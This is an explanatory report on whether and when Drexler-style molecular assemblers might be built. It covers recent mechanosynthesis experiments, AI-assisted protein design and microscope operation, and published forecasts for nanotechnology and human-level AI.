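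Drexler's assembler would work by positional assembly. It would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, so that a bond forms only there. Making bonds this way is called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and chemists choose the ingredients and conditions so that most collisions give the right product. By repeating mechanosynthesis with different tools, the assembler could build a stiff solid such as diamond, then gears, bearings and motors, and finally the parts of another assembler.

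A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and one machine placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to assemble it. Drexler's proposal therefore requires enormous numbers of machines, which would have to build one another. In *Engines of Creation*, he imagined a machine of about a billion atoms that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. With enough energy and raw material, 36 doublings would turn one machine into 68 billion in ten hours.

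*Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book, supplied the calculations. One of them concerns heat, which makes every tool tip tremble. The typical sideways displacement x of a tip is

x = √(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness of the arm that holds the tip. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, x is about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip strays more than 0.1 nanometres in one particular direction. That is five times the typical displacement, and on a normal distribution it happens about four times in ten million. With twice the stiffness, it happens about twice in a trillion. This is why Drexler's designs use very stiff materials. The calculation covers only misplacement, though, and a perfectly placed molecule can still react in the wrong way.

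Drexler concluded that each device could carry out more than a million operations a second. He replaced the free-floating assemblers of his first book with a factory in which rows of fixed devices make small parts and larger machines join them into bigger ones. He calculated that a factory could build a one-kilogram object in under three hours, and that such factories could double their productive capacity in about the same time. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would have no use for machines that roam freely and copy themselves.

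### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C₆₀, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction involves perhaps five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre wide. A machine would have to control all of them to control the reaction, and its fingers, also made of atoms, wouldn't fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

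Drexler replied in an open letter, and the magazine C&EN published an exchange between the two in December 2003. Drexler said his designs had no such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without gripping every atom, and that an assembler would likewise hold one reactive group on a larger molecular handle. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, so machines like them couldn't make the metals, semiconductors and other materials Drexler had in mind. Drexler said his machines would work in a vacuum, without enzymes, and would prevent unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley maintained that pushing two molecules together along a few directions is not enough to make them react as intended.

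Smalley also had a political concern. According to C&EN, he feared that speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology would cost the field public support.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers and water. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. But Smalley's last objection was about what happens when two particular molecules meet, and neither man had experiments that could settle it. The New Atlantis was therefore right that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, but that doesn't show that his designs can be built.

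### What the 2006 review could not predict

The US Congress asked for an assessment of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules form structures on their own as they jostle together. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found this feasible for making materials and moderately complex devices. But simple self-assembly can't correct errors. If each step fails with probability p, a structure of N steps has no errors with probability (1 − p)^N. At a 1% failure rate, that probability is 37% for a hundred steps and 0.004% for a thousand.

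The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments for his factories used established science, but found the factories' feasibility hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to current studies of space elevators. Engineers have since built the rockets but not the elevators, so the comparison is not evidence for or against the factories' feasibility.

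The committee concluded that the range of reactions such factories could carry out, their error rates, their speed and their energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted". It found the best research path equally unpredictable and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The review therefore gave forecasters no basis for dating the technology or ruling it out.

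The committee did extrapolate one trend, in lithography, the process that prints circuits on chips. If the smallest features kept halving in size every five years, industry would reach atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. But the committee added that silicon transistors stop working near that size, which might remove the reason to continue. Atomic-scale printing also wouldn't be an assembler, since it makes patterns on a surface and not solid machinery.

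### Moving atoms with a microscope

Most experiments on placing atoms use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp needle less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the current between them. An operator can also use the needle to push or pull atoms. In 1989, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used one of these microscopes to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms on nickel. Xenon barely sticks to nickel, so the atoms were easy to move but stayed in place only at temperatures near absolute zero.

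An assembler has to make and break covalent bonds, the strong bonds that hold diamond and silicon together. In the 1990s, Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with an electric current. Australian researchers later used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used mechanical contact alone to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put silicon atoms back, an early case of mechanosynthesis.

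These experiments were slow, and the needle's tip often changed shape. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that did much of the work. The system slid carbon monoxide molecules across copper and learned from each attempt which voltage, current and speed brought them closer to their targets. It arranged 37 molecules in a regular lattice, and measurements of the electrons beneath them matched the signature expected of graphene, a single layer of carbon. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that this took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or about 24 moves and 40 minutes per molecule. A person still had to repair the needle from time to time. The molecules don't bond to one another, so this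 is a faster way to do what IBM did in 1989 and only an indirect step towards an assembler.

### Mechanosynthesis in 2025 and 2026

The work closest to Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have designed molecular manufacturing systems for decades.

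The needle of an ordinary scanning tunneling microscope is a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its tip are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoided this problem by swapping the roles of needle and surface. Their needle ends in a flat patch of silicon, which is the workpiece, and the tools are tall molecules standing on the surface opposite. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and, at the top, a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine, leaving the carbon highly reactive. The researchers then line up the tool with a chosen hydrogen atom on the workpiece, set the voltage to zero, bring the two together and draw them apart. The tool removed the hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

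Adding atoms is harder than removing them, because the tool has to release them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) first removed two hydrogen atoms to expose reactive silicon. They then moved the workpiece closer in steps of a twentieth of a nanometre until the tool's carbon pair bonded to it. As they pulled back, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke and the pair stayed on the silicon. This worked in 184 of 197 trials, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs (18 atoms) in an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

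Two such chains side by side take four steps, with measured success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. If the steps are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 70% of the time.

These results count heavily against Smalley's general claim. Cowie and colleagues made an intended reaction happen in a vacuum, with no water and no current, by moving two objects together along a single line. But the experiment also supports the 2006 review's caution. Calculations put the strengths of the two competing bonds within about 1% of each other, with the carbon's bond to the tool slightly stronger, so theory alone would not have shown that the tool would release its carbon.

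Sticky fingers were a real problem on a different surface. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen. It delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 trials (54%), and in many of the others it tore out a silicon atom. The team couldn't reliably plan sequences of more than about five steps. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms on purpose, giving it shorter legs and replacing the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair with a carbon atom. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 trials at 77 degrees above it. The team removed about ten atoms in sequence to cut an L shape, and in another experiment they picked up a stray atom to correct a mistake.

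Even 163 successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of around 2%, which would spoil most structures that take a hundred steps to build. The company has also filed patents and keeps the underlying data private, so outsiders can't easily check how it classified each result.

### DNA, molecular machines and proteins

Other groups work closer to Drexler's original starting point, with molecules that assemble themselves in water. In 2006 Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami, in which about two hundred short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape roughly 100 nanometres across. The strands assemble without anyone moving them into place because each short strand sticks only to matching parts of the long one. In 2018, researchers in Munich built a DNA arm that electric fields could swing between positions. The same year, a team in China injected mice with DNA tubes that opened at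 tumours and released a protein that clots blood.

These are real nanoscale devices, and one worked inside an animal. But DNA structures are far less stiff than diamond. According to a review of the field described in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026), stability, manufacturing at scale, safety and immune reactions remain barriers to wider use.

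Chemists have also made machines from much smaller molecules, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester built a ring that travels along a molecular thread, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. It works on the same principle as a ribosome but takes hours to form each bond, whereas a ribosome forms several every second. Chemists also can't give it new instructions, because the order of the amino acids is built into the thread.

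Protein design, which Drexler treated as the first step towards nanotechnology, has advanced further. Software can now design proteins that fold and bind as intended. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, describes a trial in which Anthropic's Claude chose and ran specialised design programs by itself. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and found that 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets.

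OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes a general-purpose model that designs protein shapes itself by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the results. In the first experiment, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. Specialised programs supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In a second experiment, GPT-6 redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound.

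A protein that binds to a target can be a valuable drug, but it has no moving parts and does not build anything. Drexler's plan would require proteins that lock together into a stiff frame, move on command and hold reactive molecules in position. Success at binding shows that engineers can specify a protein's shape, which is necessary for the plan but probably not the hardest part.

### What is still missing

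The distance from these results to a general assembler is easiest to see item by item.

| What an assembler needs | Best mechanosynthesis results so far |
|---|---|
| Tools for many kinds of atoms | Tools that add carbon pairs or remove hydrogen or silicon |
| Tools it can recharge | A fresh tool molecule for each transfer |
| Solid three-dimensional parts | Four-carbon chains on a surface |
| Very few errors | 3% to 16% failures when adding carbon |
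| Millions of operations a second | One site at a time, with an image after each approach |
| Room-temperature operation | 4 degrees above absolute zero for adding carbon, 77 for removing silicon |
| The ability to build its own parts | None |

Some of these gaps are enormous. To have an even chance of completing a billion steps without a mistake, a machine could fail on only about seven steps in ten billion. The 6.6% failure rate for placing a single carbon pair is about a hundred million times higher. Error correction would relax the requirement, but the machine would have to detect each mistake quickly. At one move a minute, a billion moves would take 1,900 years. Cooling also makes the task easier than it would be at room temperature, where, by Drexler's formula, a tool trembles almost nine times as much as at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

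The DNA tubes tested in mice performed one action once, but a robot that connects neurons to a computer has to do much more. It has to pass through capillaries less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, cross the barrier that keeps most foreign material out of the brain, and find a useful position. There it needs power, a way to detect and trigger nerve signals, and a way to exchange data with equipment outside the skull. Millions of these robots must do all this for years without provoking the immune system or blocking a blood vessel.

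In 1998 Freitas published a design for a much simpler medical robot, an artificial red blood cell that would only store and release gases. It would contain 18 billion atoms, a billion times as many as the X that Cowie and colleagues built. However, a neural robot might not need an assembler. If engineers could make one from DNA, proteins or very small chips, it could arrive well before general molecular manufacturing. A forecaster should therefore give neural robots and general molecular manufacturing separate date distributions.

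### Why there is no index of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on tests that many AI models share and can take within days. Laboratories that work on nanotechnology have no common test. They use different materials at different temperatures for different purposes, and an experiment can take years to set up. The results for placing atoms show how much the answer depends on what one counts:

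| Work | What the researchers did | Covalent bonds | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigler and Schweizer, 1989 | Arranged 35 xenon atoms | No | No comparable figure |
| Narasimha and colleagues, 2025 | Arranged 37 molecules | No | About 24 moves per molecule |
| Cowie and colleagues, 2026 | Added 18 carbon atoms | Made | 93% for a single pair |
| Blue and colleagues, 2026 | Removed about 10 silicon atoms | Broken | 163 of 163 trials |

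The field has hardly advanced since 1989 if progress is measured by the number of atoms, but it has advanced a great deal, much of it within seven months, if progress is measured by control over strong bonds. There is no agreed rule for how many weakly held atoms are worth one covalent bond. Protein designers share some tests. On one of them, MotifBench, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for the specialised program RFdiffusion. But that test runs on a computer. In the laboratory, RFdiffusion's original 19% success rate, OpenAI's 10.9% and Anthropic's 27% come from different sets of targets, so they can't be ranked or joined into a trend.

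Kurzweil's measure, the shrinking size of mechanical and electronic parts, has a long record but mostly describes the first kind of nanotechnology. Farmer and Lafond's method needs many years of data, but the data on adding carbon by mechanosynthesis cover only a few months and come from a single company.

Even good data on the number of atoms in the largest structure might mislead. Going from 18 atoms to 18 billion takes thirty doublings, which would take 30 years at one a year and 60 at one every two years. But a single assembler working at Drexler's speed could build an 18-billion-atom device in five hours. The number could therefore stay low for decades while researchers solved the problems of tools, errors and temperature, and then jump within a day. Slow growth is only weak evidence that assemblers are far off, and a sudden doubling would be equally weak evidence that they are near.

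## Nanotechnology forecasts and what AI could change

There is no trend to extrapolate for advanced nanotechnology, so forecasts of when it will arrive have to rely on judgment. Few people have made such forecasts carefully, and their estimates are much rougher than those for AI. The most detailed estimate also depends on when AI arrives, because advanced AI could do much of the research.

### Open Philanthropy's interviews

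In 2015 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, considered whether to fund work on the dangers of atomically precise manufacturing. Its *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) describes a "shallow investigation" that consisted mainly of conversations with five people: Drexler, his co-author Chris Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy.

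Drexler and Phoenix thought a version of the technology powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it later. Open Philanthropy gave no date or probability of its own and found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible.

That decade has now passed, but the heavy investment never came, so events haven't tested the forecast. The interviewees also disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler blamed confusion about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. Jones still thought about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. Money would help more if Drexler is right, in which case a determined funder could bring the date forward by decades.

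The interviewees also disagreed about which route to take. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone favoured starting with biological molecules that assemble themselves in water, while Moriarty preferred moving atoms with a microscope. Jones doubted that soft molecular machines could ever lead to the stiff ones in Drexler's factory designs, but couldn't rule it out. Because the review had only five interviewees, two of them leading advocates, it is more useful as a record of these disagreements than as a forecast.

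### Snodin's probabilities

*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022) gives the most explicit estimate. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Ben Snodin, who has a PhD in a relevant field, had worked on the subject for the equivalent of about nine months full-time. He set a threshold well below Drexler's. The technology must make a wide range of high-performance products for at most $1,000 a kilogram, and the machinery must produce its own weight in products within three days, but it need not place every atom exactly.

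| Question | Snodin's guess |
|---|---|
| Is the technology possible in principle? | 20–70% |
| Median arrival date, if it is possible | 2110 |
| Arrival by 2040, before transformative AI | 1–2% |
| Arrival by 2040, after transformative AI | about 3% |
| Arrival by 2040 in total | 4–5% |

"Transformative AI" here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Snodin got the 3% by multiplying a 16% chance that such AI arrives by 2040, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that AI would then lead to its development before 2040.

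The 2110 median applies only if the technology is possible. If the chance of that is 50%, the overall chance of arrival by 2110 is 25%, and there is no overall median date. The median also depends on progress speeding up. Snodin guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace, the remaining 90% would take another 315 years, so reaching the goal by 2110 requires an average pace about 3.6 times as fast. He also cites a 2013 guess of 100 to 300 years by the economist Robin Hanson.

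Snodin describes his dates as "very made up and not stable". The calculation is still useful because a reader can replace one number and keep the rest. Someone who gives transformative AI a 70% chance by 2040 would get a 14% chance of nanotechnology following it, instead of 3%. Using Snodin's full range for feasibility gives 6% to 20%. If AI is also likely to arrive early in that period, the 40% should rise too, since AI would have longer to develop nanotechnology.

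Laboratory results since 2022 also justify adjusting Snodin's forecast somewhat. He thought that if the technology proved much easier than it seemed, the most likely reason would be surprisingly quick progress with scanning probe microscopes. The carbon-placing experiments of 2025 and 2026 are progress of that kind, and they come from the Canadian project he named as one of the two main efforts. But they provide only a small part of what an assembler needs, so they are a better reason to raise the low end of his feasibility range than to expect factories by 2040.

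### What forecasting sites add

Forecasting sites have produced higher probabilities with less work. In late 2024, 19 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* gave a 24% chance by 2030, 56% by 2040 and 77% by 2050. These figures are for proof that the technology could work, which might come decades before a working factory. Yet the 77% is higher than the top of Snodin's range for whether the technology is possible at all. Either the forecasters were much more optimistic than Snodin or they had a weaker kind of proof in mind.

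On the play-money betting site Manifold, the question *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* used Snodin's definition of a working manufacturing system. In May 2026 its price implied a 13% chance, about three times Snodin's figure for a deadline ten years later, though very few people had traded. Snodin expected a long and conspicuous period of development first, with many companies and universities involved, as in AI today. Open Philanthropy's interviewees also thought sudden progress was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government developed the technology in secret. No development effort on that scale is visible at the end of 2026, so 13% by 2030 is hard to defend unless AI compresses the whole period into three years.

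Another Manifold question, *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take*, concerns this compression. In April 2025, traders gave a 51% chance that the first general assembler would follow six months to a year after AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. They gave 9% to the following year and 30% to anything longer. They gave only 1.5% to the outcome that includes assemblers being physically impossible, a possibility Snodin considered about as likely as not. Traders have little reason to bet on impossibility because they might wait until 2070 to collect, so the prices are weak evidence of how long the gap would be.

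### How AI could shorten the path

Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that automated design systems would make it possible to design nanosystems too complex for human engineers. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote about nanotechnology for the Foresight Institute, thought events had already confirmed the general point. In the institute's *Nanotech and AI*, written around 2009, he noted that nobody could design a modern computer chip with pencil and paper. In the 1990s he had written a program that designed a microprocessor from a list of the instructions the chip should carry out.

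Protein design is the best recent example of how AI could speed up nanotechnology. Drexler's *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* argues that the difficulty of designing proteins held up his proposed path for forty years and that AI has now removed the obstacle. He expects design to be the main bottleneck in later stages too, and therefore expects AI to determine how fast they proceed. Better simulation would also make design easier. If a program could reliably predict which of a million molecular tools would work, a laboratory could avoid most of its failures.

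AI can also operate the instruments. The tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope must be in good condition before an experiment can start, and preparing one can take an expert hours of trial and error. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this job to general-purpose language models after a human expert had taught them the procedure. The researchers deliberately damaged a tip, and a model from OpenAI restored it in 71 minutes without further help. A model from Anthropic prepared a different tip in 116 minutes, although the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed. A human expert confirmed both results from the images.

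Such a system saves work and could run day and night, though preparing a tip is only the first step in an experiment. A laboratory with many microscopes could use it to try many tools at once without training a specialist for each.

### What would still take time

In the same trials, the models met obstacles that more thinking couldn't remove. In one run, Cheng and colleagues gave a model a bent tip without telling it. The model tried every procedure it had and stopped without identifying the cause, and the human expert who took over couldn't get a good image either. In another run, a model spent 222 minutes looking for a clean patch of the sample and found none within reach. A person then turned the sample holder by hand, and the model finished the job in 29 minutes. When the motor first jammed, a model ordered 6,000 steps, but the tip moved only about 6.5 nanometres.

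Engineers could fix these particular failures by motorising the sample holder and adding better sensors, but they would still have to build each improvement and find out what else goes wrong. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) review two decades of such work at the University of Nottingham, in the group led by Moriarty, one of Open Philanthropy's interviewees. They consider how close AI control and error correction could bring microscopes to Drexler's factories, and conclude that anything even remotely similar would need far more than a method for moving atoms. The system would also have to recognise what it was looking at and decide what to do next. They expect irregular tips to be a particularly hard problem for AI.

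One of their own experiments shows why. They wanted to place a copper atom beside another on a copper surface. When the tip was directly above the atom already there, they only pushed that atom sideways, but the transfer worked when they moved the tip slightly off centre. A good enough simulation might have predicted this, but the carbon experiments showed that calculation can't always replace a trial.

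How much AI speeds up nanotechnology depends on how many experiments must be done in sequence. Suppose, hypothetically, that developing nanobots takes forty rounds of research, each with three months of design and three months of experiments. Without AI, the work would take twenty years. If AI makes design instantaneous, it takes ten. If automated laboratories also cut each round of experiments to one month, it takes a little over three. If simulation instead halves the number of rounds, and experiments still take three months each, it takes five. Extra laboratories can test more designs per round, but each round still has to wait for the results of the previous one.

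Some steps are especially hard to speed up. Doctors have to watch patients for five years to learn whether a device in the brain causes harm after five years, no matter how intelligent the AI that designed it is.

Funding is another limit. Snodin estimated that only $10 million to $100 million a year went to work aimed fairly directly at advanced nanotechnology, and he saw few commercial uses for the early steps. AI makes design cheaper, but a laboratory still has to buy microscopes, vacuum chambers and cooling equipment. Success in AI might even weaken the case for funding nanotechnology. Drexler now considers physical technologies secondary, because AI-driven robotics, manufacturing and research would have broadly similar effects on the world. He gives no date in his article and writes that the chain of required developments "remains long".

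### Which technology comes first

Writers on nanotechnology debated when it would arrive long before AI could help. Hall guessed around 2009 that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade beyond that. In another essay for the Foresight Institute, he thought a major effort on many routes at once might produce early laboratory prototypes of nanomachinery within a decade. He didn't expect anyone to pay for such an effort, so he put the date at 2030 or even 2040. He compared this forecast to guessing in 1960 when people would have reached the Moon without the Apollo programme.

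Hall expected AI to come before nanotechnology because it would attract more money as it became useful and because cheaper computers would let more people experiment. He saw an argument for the opposite order, since engineers knew roughly what a molecular factory should look like, while nobody knew how to make a mind that could extend itself. The order he predicted now looks right, largely for the reasons he gave. He also expected AI engineers to shorten the time between the first nanomachines in a laboratory and their practical use.

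Recent work on the economy after human-level AI puts nanotechnology later still. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages of growth in physical production. AI first directs human workers, which might raise output about tenfold. Robots then replace them and build more robots, at first doubling in number in about a year. Nanotechnology comes last, when larger machines copy themselves about as fast as they can and only smaller ones could do it faster. Davidson kept this order in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast from January 2026.

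Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to lag behind AI because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once but would need years to build millions of robots. They call their paper a rough research note and allow that AI might develop nanotechnology quickly, before the robot boom. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US data on what 402 industries buy from one another and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Growth would be slower at first, with total output taking several years to double and electricity generation about four.

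Binder assumes no new technology, so his figures can't directly show when nanotechnology will arrive, but they show roughly how long it would be delayed if it had to wait for ordinary industry to grow. A hundredfold expansion takes almost seven doublings, or about seven years at full speed after several years of preparation. Mass production of nanobots might have to wait that long, but the first working nanobot might come sooner, because a research laboratory needs only a tiny share of an economy's output.

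### Combining two uncertain dates

If a singularity needs both AI and nanotechnology, it can't happen before the later of the two arrives. If either is enough, its date depends on the earlier one. Because the arrival dates are uncertain, a forecaster has to combine the probabilities that each technology arrives by a given year, and she can't simply multiply them if one technology helps to produce the other.

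The numbers in this example are invented. The third column gives the chance of nanotechnology by 2045 if AI arrives in the period shown.

| AI arrives | Probability | Chance of nanotechnology by 2045 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Between 2035 and 2045 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Later | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The products add up to a probability of 0.38 that nanotechnology arrives by 2045, compared with 0.9 for AI. The top two rows cover the cases in which both arrive by then, so the probability of both is 0.35 + 0.02, or 0.37. The probability that at least one arrives is 0.9 + 0.01, or 0.91, where 0.01 is the probability that nanotechnology arrives without AI.

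If the dates are treated as independent, the probability that both AI and nanotechnology arrive by 2045 is 0.9 × 0.38, or 0.34, and the probability that at least one does is 0.94. The error from assuming independence is small here because AI is very likely by 2045. If AI and nanotechnology each had a probability of 0.4, independence would give 0.16 for both, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

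Whether the singularity requires both technologies or only one matters far more. With these numbers, the median date is before 2035 if either technology is enough and after 2045 if both are needed. Two people who agree on every entry in the table could therefore give dates more than ten years apart.

### When AI forecasts move earlier

If new evidence makes the forecaster certain that AI will arrive by 2035, her probability of having both technologies by 2045 rises from 0.37 to only 0.5, because she gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 even if AI comes early. To go higher, she needs a reason to think AI would speed up the development of nanobots or arrive early enough to leave more time for it.

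The effect of that extra time depends on how much AI speeds up the research. Suppose nanobots need another 60 years of work at today's pace, counting from 2026, and AI then makes the work s times as fast. If AI arrives in 2035, nine years of work are done and 51 remain. With s = 5, these take about ten years, and nanobots arrive in 2045. If AI arrives in 2030 instead, 56 years of work remain and take about eleven years, so nanobots arrive in 2041. Moving AI forward by five years moves nanobots forward by four. In general, each year gained on AI brings nanobots forward by

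1 − 1/s years

This is half a year if AI doubles the pace and nothing if AI doesn't help. The total also changes with s. If AI arrives in 2035 but only doubles the pace, nanobots arrive around 2060.

Kurzweil keeps his singularity date at 2045 even though he thinks AI may pass his Turing test before 2029. This seems odd because he also expects each technology to accelerate the next, which implies that s is well above 1 and that earlier AI should bring his singularity forward. An unchanged date would make sense if human-level AI barely sped up work on nanobots, or if the date depended on something AI can't hurry, such as long medical trials.

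An early AI date isn't enough to make 2045 likely either. Kurzweil's merger also requires the digital part of the mind to grow for several years after the nanobots work, so in the invented example its probability by 2045 would be below 0.37. Snodin and the forecasting sites estimated dates for molecular manufacturing, not for robots that link neurons to a computer. Those robots could arrive earlier or later.

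## What forecasters and surveys now say

Far more people forecast AI than nanotechnology, and the AI forecasts differ by decades. In spring 2026 a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for broadly human-level AI, provided it arrives this century. In November a small group of modellers expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. Panellists mostly rely on judgment, while modellers calculate dates from explicit assumptions.

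### Panels and researcher surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of these superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament held by a US intelligence research agency.

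The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The arrival date is the year in which more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

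The headline year of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Multiplying the forecast probabilities by 0.8 to account for that chance gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it treats a group's medians as one person's forecast.

On average, the same experts gave AI a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as the invention of agriculture by 2040. Either many of them expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, or their answers to the two questions are not quite consistent.

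The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling about every seven months, although METR had already measured a faster pace for recent models. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The median expert expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Reaching 8 hours from Mythos Preview's level takes 1.4 doublings, or about ten months if each doubling takes seven months and six months if each takes 4.3. The panel's late dates therefore come partly from doubts about an intelligence explosion and partly from many panellists' expectation that ordinary progress would be slower than it had recently been.

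Surveys of AI researchers reach more people but take longer to appear. In April, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The latest large survey they cite dates from late 2023, before the first reasoning models. The 2,778 researchers surveyed gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", compared with 2060 a year earlier. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defines the term as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

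The survey's median forecast for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years after its median for AI that can do every task. This gap comes largely from how people respond to the wording, since an occupation consists of tasks and AI that can do every task could do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as ability, but the survey's definition requires only that machines *could* be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Even with the same definition, asking for the probability by a given year instead of the year for a given probability can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

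### Metaculus

Surveys record answers at one point in time, but forecasters on Metaculus can revise theirs whenever they like. Nearly 2,000 have forecast when someone will announce the first general AI system. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the median forecasts for 2021 to 2023, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the median for February 2026. The other medians come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and the site's more recent list of AI questions.

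| Date of forecast | Median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| Second half of 2026, before METR's assessment | November 2030 | 4 |

The forecasters' views have changed more since February 2025 than their nearly unchanged median suggests. That month, they gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026, and that date has passed without it happening. Ruling out those early dates, with no other new evidence, would have moved their median to about 2033. Their median is instead 2030, so evidence from 2026 brought it forward by about three years, roughly cancelling the delay.

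The middle half of the latest distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036. According to The Decoder, the question requires a single system to pass a hostile version of the Turing test, show expertise in many fields and have robotic skills such as assembling things from written instructions. 80,000 Hours objects that robotics lags behind, so AI could do most remote office work years before it met this definition.

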